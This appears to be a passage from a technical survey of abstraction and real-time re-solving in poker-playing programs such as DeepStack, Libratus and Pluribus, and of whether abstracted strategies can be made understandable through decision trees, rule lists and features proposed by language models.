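Player 2 can always fall back on the blueprint, so entering is worth no more to player 1 than the fixed payment. The method is safe because, in the solution, player 1 cannot earn more than before with either side of the coin, however player 1 behaved earlier.

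However, re-solving may return the blueprint unchanged, including its forfeits. Later versions try to improve on it. Maxmargin solving, by Moravčík and co-workers, maximizes the smallest amount, across private situations, by which player 1's earnings fall below the fixed payments. Reach solving, by Brown and Sandholm, also accounts for earlier mistakes. Player 1 gives up 0.50 by playing heads instead of selling it, so player 2 can raise the fixed payment for heads from 0 to 0.50 and concentrate on tails. Ordinary re-solving finds the right answer if the fixed payments are player 1's true equilibrium values.

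| Player 2's method | Fixed payments for heads and tails | Chance of guessing heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | 50% (25% forfeit) | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | – | 100% | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 0 and 0.50 | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with reach | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Re-solving with equilibrium values | 0.50 and −0.50 | 25% | 0 |

Nobody knows the equilibrium values in a large game, but a coarse model can estimate them well even when its strategy is poor. Brown and Sandholm solved a two-round version of hold'em with an abstraction 0.02 per cent of its size. The resulting strategies were exploitable by 112 and 21 thousandths of a big blind in the two seats, but the abstraction's estimate of the second seat's value was 35, and the true value was 37. A strategy computed from such estimates is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the blueprint.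 But Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the strategy maxmargin produces is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one available by changing only the re-solved parts of the game.

They then measured the exploitability of each method in a larger two-round game. The blueprint grouped flop situations into buckets, and each method recomputed the strategy after the flop, treating every hand separately. The method in the last row combines reach solving with estimated values. It also treats each estimate as uncertain, so that the solver does not give up a large gain against one hand to avoid a tiny loss against another.

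| Strategy after the flop | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach solving with uncertain estimates | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did well in two columns but made the best blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A program's designers could not detect this in no-limit hold'em because they cannot measure exploitability there.

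### Answering a bet that the model lacks

Re-solving also replaces action translation, which treats an unlisted bet as a listed one. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program builds a new small game that begins right after it, with the real pot and stacks. The program assigns each opposing hand a fixed payoff equal to the most it could have earned with a listed move, and aims for a solution that makes the opponent no better off for having made the unlisted bet. If the opponent makes another unlisted bet later, the program repeats the procedure inside the new solution, which is why the method is called nested solving.

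Brown and Sandholm tested this on the two-round game with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot, giving one player a model without the 0.75 bet. With the pseudo-harmonic rule, that player was exploitable by 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Nested solving reduced this to 119 in its best version and about 150 in its worst.

### What four poker programs merged and recomputed

Bowling and colleagues computed the whole strategy of their limit hold'em program, Cepheus, in advance, so it needed no re-solving. Their computation also proved the common belief that the dealer has a significant advantage. In no-limit hold'em, programs based on abstraction were still losing to people. In 2015 professionals beat one such program, Claudico, by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths sizeable.

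DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) keeps no strategy for the whole game. It re-solves every time it must act, plays one move and discards the strategy. Between moves it stores only how likely it would be to hold each hand, given its own past play, and the value the opponent could expect with each hand. Neither record changes when the opponent bets, so the program doesn't need to translate bets, and the next solution starts from the actual pot.

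Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so DeepStack looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest. A chess program can give a single value to each position where its search stops. This fails when information is hidden, as a variant of rock-paper-scissors shows. Any round with scissors counts double, so the best strategy plays scissors 20 per cent of the time and the other two moves 40 per cent each. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move is worth zero. A player who looks only one move ahead may therefore choose rock every time, and the opponent can then switch to paper.

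A value therefore has to reflect how the player reached that point. DeepStack's neural networks take in the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, and output a value for every hand. While solving, CFR calls the networks again as these probabilities change. To train the main network, Moravčík and colleagues solved 10 million random situations on the turn. They proved that DeepStack's exploitability falls towards zero as the value errors shrink and the number of CFR passes grows. The proof assumes that the program considers every bet, so it does not cover the program that played, which considered only two or three bet sizes and all-in to act within five seconds.

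In late 2016, thirty-three professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. It beat ten of the eleven players who finished their 3,000 hands by a statistically significant margin. Local best response, which had won thousands of mbb per hand from earlier programs, lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. This result doesn't establish how exploitable DeepStack is, but it rules out the weakness that the older programs shared.

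Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, combined a detailed blueprint with nested solving. The blueprint kept every hand separate in the first two rounds and merged hands into 2.5 million buckets on the turn and 1.25 million on the river (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). In the first two rounds, Libratus played from the blueprint and rounded any bet size the blueprint lacked to one it included. Each night it computed responses to the missing first-round sizes that its opponents had used most. From the turn onwards, it solved the rest of the game with all hands separate, using the buckets only to estimate hand values. It used unsafe solving once per hand, on first reaching the turn, because that worked well in practice.

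In January 2017 Libratus beat four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Recomputing during play improved its results against Baby Tartanian8. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while Libratus with nested solving won by 63 ± 28.

Libratus needed a supercomputer, partly because it always solved to the end of the hand. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, stopped the search earlier and let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. In the rock-paper-scissors example, letting the opponent switch to paper reveals that always playing rock is a mistake. With only one strategy for the opponent, the method was more exploitable than translating an unlisted bet. With sixteen, it was nearly as good as having the bet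 in the model from the start. Their program, Modicum, took 700 core-hours to prepare, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. Modicum beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6, plus or minus 5, while Modicum's blueprint alone lost by 57.

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), applied the idea to six players. It gave every player four continuations: the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. Pluribus merges hands only when it reasons about rounds after the current one. Computing the blueprint would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

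With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything against arbitrary opponents. If several people each want to stand as far as possible from the others on a ring, any even spacing is an equilibrium, but people who pick different even spacings may end up side by side. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by its winnings against professionals. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand when playing against five professionals, with a standard error of 25. When five copies of it played against one professional, they won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

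| Program | Merged or dropped in advance | Computed during play |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (limit) | Only hands equivalent by suit | Nothing, since the whole strategy is solved beforehand |
| DeepStack | Most bet sizes, and hands in the networks' input | Every decision, looking a few moves ahead |
| Libratus | Most bet sizes, and hands on the turn and river | Everything from the turn on, to the end of the hand |
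| Pluribus | All but 1 to 14 bet sizes, and hands after the first round | Nearly everything after the first round, looking a few moves ahead |

All three no-limit programs still use abstraction for the distant future, where a mistake affects only an estimate, but they keep full detail where they have to act.

### Grouping nodes while searching a decision process

In a Markov decision process, a planner can search forward from the current state without any fixed payoffs, because a state's value does not depend on what might have happened elsewhere. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many futures and stores them as a tree, where each node keeps the average result of the simulations that passed through it. The search selects moves by their average result plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.

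The main difficulty with Monte Carlo tree search is that the number of visits per node falls quickly with depth. With 1,000 simulations and ten moves at each step, a sequence of two moves gets about ten visits on average, and a sequence of three gets one. Grouping helps because similar nodes can pool their results. An algorithm can apply approximate homomorphism inside the tree by grouping moves that have nearly the same rewards and nearly the same chances of leading to each group of next states.

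Pooling reduces random error but introduces a fixed error. Suppose every simulation ends in a win or a loss with about equal probability, so a single result has a standard deviation of 0.5. A group contains four equally visited nodes, and one node's true value differs from the group's average by 0.05. The table gives the typical error in that node's estimate.

| Visits to each node | Node's own average | Group average |
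|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.094 |
| 75 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.051 |

The group average is better up to 75 visits and worse afterwards, and its error never falls below 0.05, however many simulations are run. The algorithm should therefore group nodes early and drop the groups as visits accumulate. It could dissolve all groups after a set number of simulations, but nodes deep in the tree may still need them. It could instead release each node once its own results clearly differ from the group's. In this example, a difference of two standard errors takes about 400 visits to appear, so a rule that waits for one would keep the group long after it had become harmful.

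Dropping groups is safer in a Markov decision process than in a game, where a finer model can give a more exploitable strategy. Once the planner has dropped every group, it runs ordinary tree search, which converges to the best move as simulations increase.

### Learned models, coarse and fine views, and learning during play

All the poker programs above need the rules of the game in a form they can search. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) removes this requirement. Its algorithm, LAMIR, learns a model and an abstraction together from complete records of play. For each public situation, one network produces a fixed number of abstract information sets. Another assigns every real information set to one of them, and a third predicts the next abstract sets, the reward and whether the game ends. Training groups information sets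 that behave alike, for example because they call for similar strategies. During play, LAMIR uses CFR to search the learned model.

The fixed number keeps the search small even when more than 10^18 hidden states are consistent with what both players know. LAMIR won up to 80 per cent of games against the network policy it had trained alongside. In small games, with enough capacity, its strategies were also less exploitable than that policy. LAMIR handles only games without chance events, such as Stratego, so it does not yet apply to poker.

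Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, keep training the playing network during the game, on the situation it has reached, without writing out the small game used in re-solving. A temporary network acts as the opponent, who either takes the fixed payoff or enters the part of the game being solved, and the main network learns from the simulated play that follows. This removes the limit on the size of that part. In Battleship, a player that trained this way won more than 80 per cent of games against one that did not.

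The safety guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the fixed payments come from the network's own value estimates instead of exact best responses. A further result bounds exploitability when strategies are penalised for moving away from the original. If the original strategy's exploitability is ε, the largest payoff is R and the penalty strength is η, re-training the strategy for the whole game gives exploitability of at most ε + R√(4ε/η). With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η = 1, the limit is 0.21, or 21 times the starting figure. In experiments on small games, however, weak strategies improved substantially and strong ones got only negligibly worse.

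Li and Huang also propose making the abstraction during play, by warming up a solver on the part of the game just reached and then grouping hands there. Wellman and Mayo (2025), in *Navigating in a Space of Game Views*, go further and treat the choice of model as open to repeated revision. They call each model of a situation a view. Analysis proceeds by solving one view, using the solution to choose the next, and repeating until a stopping rule applies. The next view may be finer, coarser or restricted to a different part of the game. Methods that add bet sizes while solving fit this description.

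Wellman and Mayo's new experiments vary the number of players. If 100 identical players each choose one of five strategies, they can divide among the strategies in about 4.6 million ways, but four players can do so in only 70. An analyst can look for equilibria in a version with few players and check them in versions with more. Wellman and Mayo report that moving between versions lets the analyst balance computation against accuracy flexibly. They also say that current methods can't choose the best model in general, so the approach helps an analyst explore models but doesn't guarantee finding a good one.

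### Is a neural network itself an abstraction?

A network with a few million weights cannot store a separate answer for each of 10^160 situations, so what it learns about one situation affects many others. It can therefore be seen as an abstraction that nobody designed. Some networks literally merge positions. The one that Brown and colleagues built for Modicum reduces each position to 34 numbers, so any two positions with the same numbers get the same values. Modicum also played somewhat worse with this network, losing to Baby Tartanian8 by 11, plus or minus 10, whereas it had won by 6 when it estimated values by simulation.

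By contrast, Moravčík and colleagues write that DeepStack has no need for explicit abstraction, although its networks receive hands sorted into 1,000 buckets. They reason that the buckets affect only estimates at the edge of the search, while DeepStack distinguishes every hand when it acts. More generally, members of a bucket must share one answer however long the solver runs, but a network can learn to separate any two inputs that differ.

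How a program uses the network matters more than what the network is called. If the network picks the moves, situations it fails to distinguish share a strategy, and an opponent can exploit this as with any bucket. Kubíček and Lisý note that agents relying on a trained network alone are usually very exploitable. If the network only estimates values for a search, its errors affect the strategy indirectly, and DeepStack's theorem limits the harm in terms of the largest error. That limit is hard to check because a network, unlike a bucket, has no list of members whose differences an analyst can measure.

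## Whether abstraction makes strategies harder to understand

Exploitability and value loss measure how much value a strategy gives up, but not whether a person can state what it does, predict its next move or explain it. That property is called interpretability, and the word covers at least three different things.

Some people call a strategy understandable when its categories have names. A poker player knows what "a pair of aces" is, but not what "bucket 4,217" is. Others mean that the strategy is short enough to hold in mind, or that its choices come with reasons that explain why it calls with one hand and folds a similar one. A strategy can have one of these properties without the others. "Always fold" is short and uses plain words, but nobody has a good reason to play that way. A complete table of equilibrium play has a clear name on every row but may have trillions of rows.

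### The argument against abstraction

A natural worry is that abstraction destroys interpretability. The argument has three premises:

1. The strategy for the ground problem was readable.
2. Merging situations removes the distinctions that reasons rest on.
3. The merged groups have no names, so nobody can say what a rule applies to.

Each of the three premises holds only for some meanings of interpretability and some kinds of abstraction. If all three held generally, anyone who shrank a problem to solve it would lose some understanding of the answer.

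### How readable the full strategy was

Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em almost without abstraction, using up to 11 terabytes for the accumulated regrets and 6 terabytes for the average strategy. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, quote these figures and find it hard to see how a person could carry out such a strategy. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, call the stored strategies of the strongest programs "unintelligible to humans".

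The solved game has 1.4 × 10^13 information sets. Reading them at one per second would take about 440,000 years. The two-bucket abstraction that Johanson and colleagues solved has 96,056, which would take 27 hours. Merging hands made the strategy much shorter but more than 200 times as exploitable. Even the shorter strategy is far too long to remember, because the player has to distinguish thousands of betting histories however few buckets there are.

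The full table has named rows, so a player can look up any hand and find out what to do, but won't learn why the hand's probabilities are what they are. Ganzfried and Yusuf illustrate this with a small game. Two players each put $0.50 into the pot and get one card from a deck of ten cards numbered 1 to 10. Each has $3 left. The first player may bet any multiple of 10 cents up to $3, and the second may call or fold.

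Suppose the pot is $1, the first player always gets either the 10 or the 1, with equal probability, and the second player always gets a card in between. At equilibrium, the first player bets $3 every time with the 10 and 75 per cent of the time with the 1. The second player calls a quarter of the time, so a bluff with the 1 wins $1 three times in four and loses $3 once in four, earning nothing on average. Checking with the 1 also earns nothing, so the first player's payoffs with that card don't explain why the betting frequency is 75 per cent.

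The reason for this bluffing rate involves the other card, the 10. If the first player bluffed with every 1, half of the $3 bets would be bluffs and the second player would profit by always calling. If the first player never bluffed, the second player would always fold and the 10 would win only the pot. When the first player bluffs with 75 per cent of 1s, three bets in seven are bluffs. A call wins $4 against a bluff and loses $3 against the 10, so on average it earns 3/7 × 4 − 4/7 × 3 = 0, and the second player can't gain by changing strategy.

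Equilibrium strategies in poker often use two actions with the same hand. Both actions must then have the same value against the equilibrium opponent, so their values cannot explain how often to choose each one. The frequencies depend on the player's range, which is the set of hands the player might hold at that point and how likely each is. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies, as precise but "not communicable". A solver's table lists frequencies and values for hundreds of hands but gives no reason why two similar hands differ.

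The premise is more plausible for a Markov decision process, where a single decision-maker never needs to randomise and chooses each action because it has the highest value. But the table can still be too long to read, as it is for the thirty-machine factory, which has a billion states.

### What merging removes

Merging hands can remove the reasons for a strategy's choices. Consider a flop of 8-6-5 in three different suits, after a player has bet and the opponent has raised. Ten-nine and jack-four both need a 7 to make a straight, and poker players call both hands "gutshots". Wang and colleagues report that in the solver's strategy, the player calls with ten-nine 63 per cent of the time and raises the other 37 per cent, but always folds jack-four of clubs.

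A 7 would give ten-nine the best possible straight and jack-four a lower one that loses to it. An abstraction that put both hands in a bucket called "gutshots" would force the player to treat them alike. The name makes the category easy to understand but doesn't explain the decision.

The reasons behind a strategy computed in an abstract game can also be misleading. When Waugh and colleagues trained a well-informed Leduc player against a restricted opponent, some of the player's frequencies made sense only as ways to exploit the restriction. An accurate explanation of those frequencies would refer to a restriction that the full game does not impose.

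But giving a reason also means leaving out details. If a player calls because the next card may complete the best straight, the same reason applies to every hand with that property. In the factory, the best policy after merging is simply to mend one machine whenever any are broken. Which machine is broken doesn't affect the decision, so merging removes nothing needed to explain it. The full table contains the same policy, but a reader would have to compare rows to find the pattern.

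The second premise is therefore mostly false for lossless abstraction. For lossy abstraction, it depends on which distinctions the abstraction removes. An error bound helps only partly, because merging two states whose action values differ slightly may lose little reward but still remove the fact that a person would cite to explain the choice.

### Whether the groups have names

Many poker buckets do lack names. A program might have 9,000 buckets on the flop, each described by its k-means centre, a list of numbers such as the probabilities in a histogram.

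Other abstractions do not make strategies harder to understand. Players already talk about half-pot, pot-sized and all-in bets, so a menu of those sizes is easier to read than thousands of separate amounts. Players also have names for the 169 classes of starting hands, such as "ace-king suited". Sorting hands by expected strength gives groups that anyone can describe, such as the strongest tenth. Some of the flop groups that Schmid and colleagues found by clustering were also recognisable.

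Whether groups have names therefore depends on how the analyst forms them. Several researchers have tried to make the groups readable, some by looking for short rules and others by choosing features with plain meanings.

### Rules short enough to remember

One approach is to assume a readable form and then compute the details. According to Ganzfried and Yusuf, Ankenman and Chen did this for simplified poker games. They guessed the general shape of the equilibrium, then solved equations for the hands at which the player must be indifferent between two actions. Ganzfried and Sandholm later found that every equilibrium they tested in the last round of limit hold'em fitted one of three such shapes. Assuming the shape also led to faster algorithms. But people found the shapes by trial and error.

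To find the rules with an algorithm, Ganzfried and Yusuf generated 100,000 random ways of dealing the cards in the ten-card game and solved each by linear programming. A full strategy for the first player has 310 probabilities, one for each of 31 bet sizes with each card, and it can change completely with the deal. Ganzfried and Yusuf then trained decision trees on 64,000 of the solved games and tested them on 16,000. Each tree leads through yes-or-no questions about the deal and the player's card to a suggested bet.

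The error fell steadily as they allowed more questions, from three levels up to twenty, but the size of the tree grew exponentially. A tree with four levels has at most 16 endings, while one with twelve may have 4,096. From a four-level tree, Ganzfried and Yusuf derived two rules:

- **The 80-20 rule:** with a hand that beats between 20 and 80 per cent of the opponent's possible hands, check or make an extremely small bet.
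- **The all-in rule:** with a hand that beats 95 per cent of them, go all-in, provided that the opponent has a strong hand at least 10 per cent of the time.

A person can certainly remember these rules, but they don't fit the exact solutions that Ganzfried and Yusuf give for two simple deals. When every card is equally likely, the 10 beats everything and the opponent has a 7, 8 or 9 a third of the time, so the rule gives a bet of $3, but the equilibrium bet is $1.80. When the first player has the 10 or the 1 and the opponent always has a middling card, the equilibrium bet with the 10 is $3, but the rule does not apply because the opponent never has a strong hand. The 80-20 rule does better. With equally likely cards, it fits the equilibrium for cards 3 to 7 but not for the 8, which beats 78 per cent of the opponent's hands and should bet $0.30, nearly a third of the pot. The rules may describe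 typical random deals better than these simple ones.

The rules also don't cover bluffing, which matters more. Suppose the first player in the 10-or-1 game always bets $3 with the 10 and always checks the 1. The opponent can fold to every bet, so the first player wins the $1 pot half the time, for an average of $0.50. With the equilibrium strategy, the first player averages $0.875. Ganzfried and Yusuf note that a player who bets one size with weak hands and another with strong hands would be very easy to exploit, and they list exploitability among the things still to measure. The error of their trees measures only the distance from the solved strategies, so it doesn't show how much someone following the rules would lose.

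They also tried memorising solved games and playing the solution of the one most like the present deal. This gave low error even with fairly few games, but they doubted that it counted as understanding or that a person could compare the deals quickly enough.

### Decision lists for games with unknown numbers

Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, considers people who know the rules of a game but learn some of its values, such as each side's chip count in poker, only when they have to act. A strategy solved for one set of values may be useless for another. He proposes a "cheat sheet", an ordered list of conditions with a strategy attached to each. The player uses the strategy attached to the first condition that holds.

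This measures how short a strategy is. Depth is the number of strategies in the list, width is the number of comparisons in each condition, and error is the most a player can lose by following the list, over all possible values of the numbers.

A list of five entries gives an exact equilibrium for any game in which two players each have two moves. The first four entries check whether any pair of moves is stable, meaning neither player would gain by changing their move. If none is, the fifth gives a formula for randomising. Suppose that in matching pennies the matching player wins $3 when both coins show heads, wins $1 when both show tails and loses $1 otherwise. No pair of moves is stable, and the formula gives a one-third probability of showing heads.

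The answer is exact but puzzling, because heads pays three times as much as tails. The opponent will avoid heads for the same reason. If the matching player shows heads one time in three, the opponent loses an average of one-third of a dollar whichever side it shows, and so has nothing to exploit. The list is short, but it gives the frequency without this explanation.

Ganzfried also gives exact lists for a simplified version of the final wager on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. For Kuhn poker with any number of cards, he gives a nearly complete list, but one probability requires a longer calculation. He hasn't proved that this solution is correct, but he has checked it numerically for up to 500 cards.

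His rule for the quiz show *Weakest Link* shows why reasons matter even when a rule is short. Three contestants remain, each votes to remove one of the others, and the last two play for the money. Let p₁ be your chance of beating the weaker opponent in the final and p₂ your chance of beating the stronger one. Let y₁ and y₂ be the chances that each of them votes against you. The rule is to vote against the weaker opponent if

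2y₁p₂ + y₂p₂ + 3y₁y₂p₁ ≥ 2y₂p₁ + y₁p₁ + 3y₁y₂p₂.

This list has a single condition, so it is as short as possible by Ganzfried's measure. But a contestant would struggle to work it out on stage and could hardly tell whether it was correct. It leaves out the case in which the two opponents vote against each other, where the contestant's vote decides who goes.

Suppose p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, the weaker opponent votes against you half the time, and the stronger one never does. The inequality becomes 0.4 ≥ 0.3, so under the rule you vote against the weaker opponent. That opponent is then always eliminated, and you win the final with probability 0.4. If you vote against the stronger opponent instead, half the time that opponent is eliminated and you win with probability 0.6. The other half of the time the vote is a three-way tie, which Ganzfried's model settles at random, and you win with probability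 (0.6 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.33. The average is 0.47, so following the rule lowers your chance of winning.

Most of these lists come from games small enough to solve with pen and paper, and Ganzfried expects that larger games often cannot be solved this way. He did not test any of the lists on people and suggests doing so in future work.

### Solver-guided decision trees

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues applied decision trees to a much larger problem, no-limit hold'em after the flop with two players left in the hand. They used data on more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver. One of the team works for GTO Wizard, which sells poker-solving software and so has a commercial interest in whether people and language models can learn from solvers.

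Their tree starts from 156 numerical summaries of the situation, such as a hand's chance of winning, its rank within the player's range and the expected value of the whole range. At each node, the tree splits a hand's probability among three branches. Each path ends in a single action, which keeps the endings simple, but the tree can still represent mixed strategies because a hand's probability is spread over several endings. For example, if 75 per cent of a hand's probability goes down one branch and 80 per cent of that reaches an ending marked "bet", this adds 60 percentage points to the frequency of betting.

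Wang and colleagues allowed only five summaries at each node to make the tree readable. They compared it with trees that could use more summaries and with a neural network that used the same ones. The distance in the table is the average difference, over the available actions, between a model's frequencies and the solver's. The loss is calculated as if the rest of the game goes as the solver predicts, so it does not measure exploitability.

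| Model | Distance from the solver | Loss, as a share of the pot | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.021 | 0.05% | about 502,000 |
| Tree with all summaries at every node | 0.031 | 0.12% | about 19,000 |
| Tree with a penalty for using many summaries | 0.057 | 0.21% | about 19,000 |
| Tree with five summaries per node | 0.087 | 0.44% | about 700 |

Wang and colleagues also measured exploitability exactly in two river endgames, with pots of 5 and 37.5 big blinds. Trees that could use all the summaries were exploitable by 0.13 to 0.15 per cent of the pot, and trees limited to five per node by 0.34 to 0.35 per cent. The limit therefore raised exploitability by only about 0.2 per cent of the pot. However, they trained the trees on the same endgames, so the results show how much is lost in compressing a known solution, not how well the trees would play in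 new situations.

Even the most restricted tree is hard to keep in mind. The river trees have 40 nodes in four levels of three-way splits, and each node has its own five summaries and weights. A person would have to combine these arithmetically and track the probability down several branches at once.

### Explaining a hand by comparing it with another

Wang and colleagues therefore explained a hand by comparing it with others, instead of asking readers to use the tree directly. They chose comparison hands in the same public situation that the solver plays differently and that take a different route through the tree. They then described the node where the routes separate and the summaries that caused the split. For ten-nine on the 8-6-5 flop, the comparison hands included the jack-four that the player should always fold.

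The readers were language models, tested in eight set-ups, that had to predict the solver's frequencies for a hand they hadn't seen. Without help, GPT-5.5 predicted that a player would fold ten-nine 88 per cent of the time and call 12 per cent. The solver's frequencies are 0 per cent folds, 63 per cent calls and 37 per cent raises, so the average difference between prediction and solver over the three actions was 0.585. After reading the comparison, the model predicted 59 per cent calls and 41 per cent raises, which reduced the average difference to 0.025.

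| What the language model received | Average distance from the solver |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| Also the numerical summaries | 0.256 |
| Also the hand's route through the tree | 0.173 |
| Also the comparison with other hands | 0.100 |

The models' most likely action matched that of the solver 57.2 per cent of the time without help and 76.1 per cent with the comparison. Adding the summaries alone made the predictions worse, although each summary had a name and a clear definition. The models apparently couldn't identify which numbers mattered in each situation. This is good evidence that named features aren't enough to make a decision understandable, at least to these models.

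The averages make the size of the improvement look more certain than it is. Wang and colleagues asked for 100 predictions in each set-up, but in the condition with comparisons they could use only 15 answers from one model and 29 from another. Each average covers only the usable answers, so different conditions cover different hands. On the hands that both conditions share, the comparison still reduced the distance from 0.170 with the route alone to 0.100. In a small version of Liar's Dice, a game of bluffing about hidden dice, it reduced the distance only from 0.116 to 0.105.

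The explanations also depend on the solver, because some summaries are quantities that only a solver can provide, such as the difference in value between folding and calling. An explanation that uses this difference comes close to stating that calling is right because it is worth more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't work at the table, where these quantities aren't available.

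One example from Wang and colleagues shows how a verbal explanation can mislead. On a flop of 4-3-3, the solver's strategy bets ten-eight of hearts 60 per cent of the time and king-nine of hearts 41 per cent. A summary called "kicker", which is 0.57 for ten-eight and 0.64 for king-nine, helps the tree separate the two hands. They interpret 0.64 as "king-high" and conclude that a king-high hand is strong enough to check, while a ten-high hand must bet.

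But the kicker in the printed examples is the rank of the lower card divided by 14, so 0.64 means a nine. Ten-nine of clubs, which appears in the same example, also has a kicker of 0.64. The language model that wrote the explanation made the same mistake. The explanation also presents a difference of 19 percentage points as a strict rule. The error is hard to notice because the explanation sounds like ordinary poker advice.

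In the same example, the model predicts king-nine of diamonds after seeing king-nine of hearts, which has identical solver frequencies. Wang and colleagues excluded such near-copies from their tests, so this example shows what the explanations look like but doesn't show that the model could apply them to a different hand.

They present the trees as rules that both people and language models could understand, but report no tests with people. A similar experiment would be easy to run with poker players, who could predict frequencies before and after reading a comparison. Language models may be a poor substitute for human readers because they can process dozens of decimals in a prompt, which most people can't, and may have learned poker concepts that a novice lacks.

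### What readable features cost

In September 2026, Li and Huang made the features used to group hands readable, instead of the strategy. Their Abstraction Agent gives a large language model a description of the game and asks for three to eight features that matter for play. Each feature has a name, a definition and an explanation of what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean. One is "nut ceiling", how close a hand can come to the strongest possible hand on the board. The model scores every hand on every feature. The program then drops features that barely vary or nearly duplicate another, and k-means groups the hands by their scores.

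They compared this with grouping by expected strength alone and with potential-aware grouping, which here used a hand's expected strength and how much that strength varies with the next card. The table gives the exploitability, in thousandths of the pot, of the lifted strategies on two turn endgames. Li and Huang compare potential-aware grouping at 50 buckets.

| Board | Buckets | Named features | Expected strength | Potential-aware |
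|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-9-9-10 | 20 | 43.7 | 33.5 | – |
| 7-9-9-10 | 50 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 5.3 |
| 7-9-9-10 | 100 | 3.6 | 9.8 | – |
| 10-6-ace-7 | 20 | 135.9 | 108.8 | – |
| 10-6-ace-7 | 50 | 48.3 | 59.2 | 25.4 |
| 10-6-ace-7 | 100 | 10.2 | 25.6 | – |

With 20 buckets, grouping by named features did 28 per cent worse on average than grouping by strength alone, but it did better with 50 and 100. Li and Huang explain that with few buckets, too few features sometimes survive filtering to beat a simple ordering by strength. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a readable strategy, because 20 groups are much easier to survey than 100.

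At 50 buckets, the potential-aware method was about half as exploitable as the named features on one board and about a third as exploitable on the other. But it needs a program that can evaluate every hand for every possible next card, while the Abstraction Agent needs only the rules in words. The difference in exploitability therefore reflects both the use of readable features and the lack of exact calculations. The best method in the comparison used only expected strength and its variability, which are also readable features. A player might describe variability as "how much the next card can change".

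Li and Huang also invented a game called ROVER Trials, so that the model couldn't rely on poker books. Each player has a hidden vehicle with an engine strength, a grip rating and one preferred type of ground. The ground becomes public between two rounds of betting, and the vehicle that travels farther wins. A weak-engined specialist and a steady vehicle may have the same expected distance but call for different betting. Grouping vehicles by the model's features produced strategies that were less exploitable than grouping them by expected distance, by 8 per cent with five buckets and 34 per cent with thirty. Grouping by features roughly matched a potential-aware method that used a simulator of the game.

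The quality of the features depends heavily on the model that proposes them. Li and Huang got the results above with GPT-5.5. On the two poker endgames with 100 buckets, groups from Llama-3.3-70B were somewhat worse than strength-based groups, and groups from Qwen-2.5-32B were two to four times as exploitable. All three models can propose features that sound sensible, so a plausible name doesn't show that a feature separates the right hands.

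### Readable features without a readable strategy

The Abstraction Agent doesn't make the resulting strategy readable. K-means may put a hand in a bucket because it scores 0.7 on nut ceiling, 0.3 on vulnerability and 0.5 on card removal, but the bucket has no name. CFR then assigns the bucket betting probabilities at each decision, and those depend on all the other buckets. A person can read what the analyst measured and still not know why the bucket raises 37 per cent of the time. Each run also prompts the language model for new features, so two runs may describe the same game in different terms.

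Action embeddings, by contrast, use features that mean nothing to a reader but often produce groups that do. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) treats each action in a game as a word and each record of play as a sentence. GloVe, an algorithm developed for language, assigns each action a list of 50 numbers so that actions that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. K-means can then group the actions. Kim and Sandholm also tried general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google, which produce such lists directly from an action's written name.

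It is easy to see what neighbours have in common. In chess, the seven actions closest to "queen to f7, giving check" were all queen checks on nearby squares, although GloVe treats each move as an indivisible symbol and has no access to the letters in its name. In a version of Kuhn poker with 256 cards, the cards closest to card 127 were all between 119 and 126. But none of the 50 numbers has a meaning that a person could state. Kim and Sandholm call the result interpretable because a reader can usually see what the members of a group share, but this doesn't tell the reader what rule formed the group.

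In the 256-card game and in Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks, groups based on embeddings generally gave less exploitable strategies than random groups, but almost always did worse than equal-sized buckets based on card strength. Training GloVe for the 256-card game also required first solving the game and generating a billion hands of equilibrium play. The paper suggests using records of human play where no solution exists.

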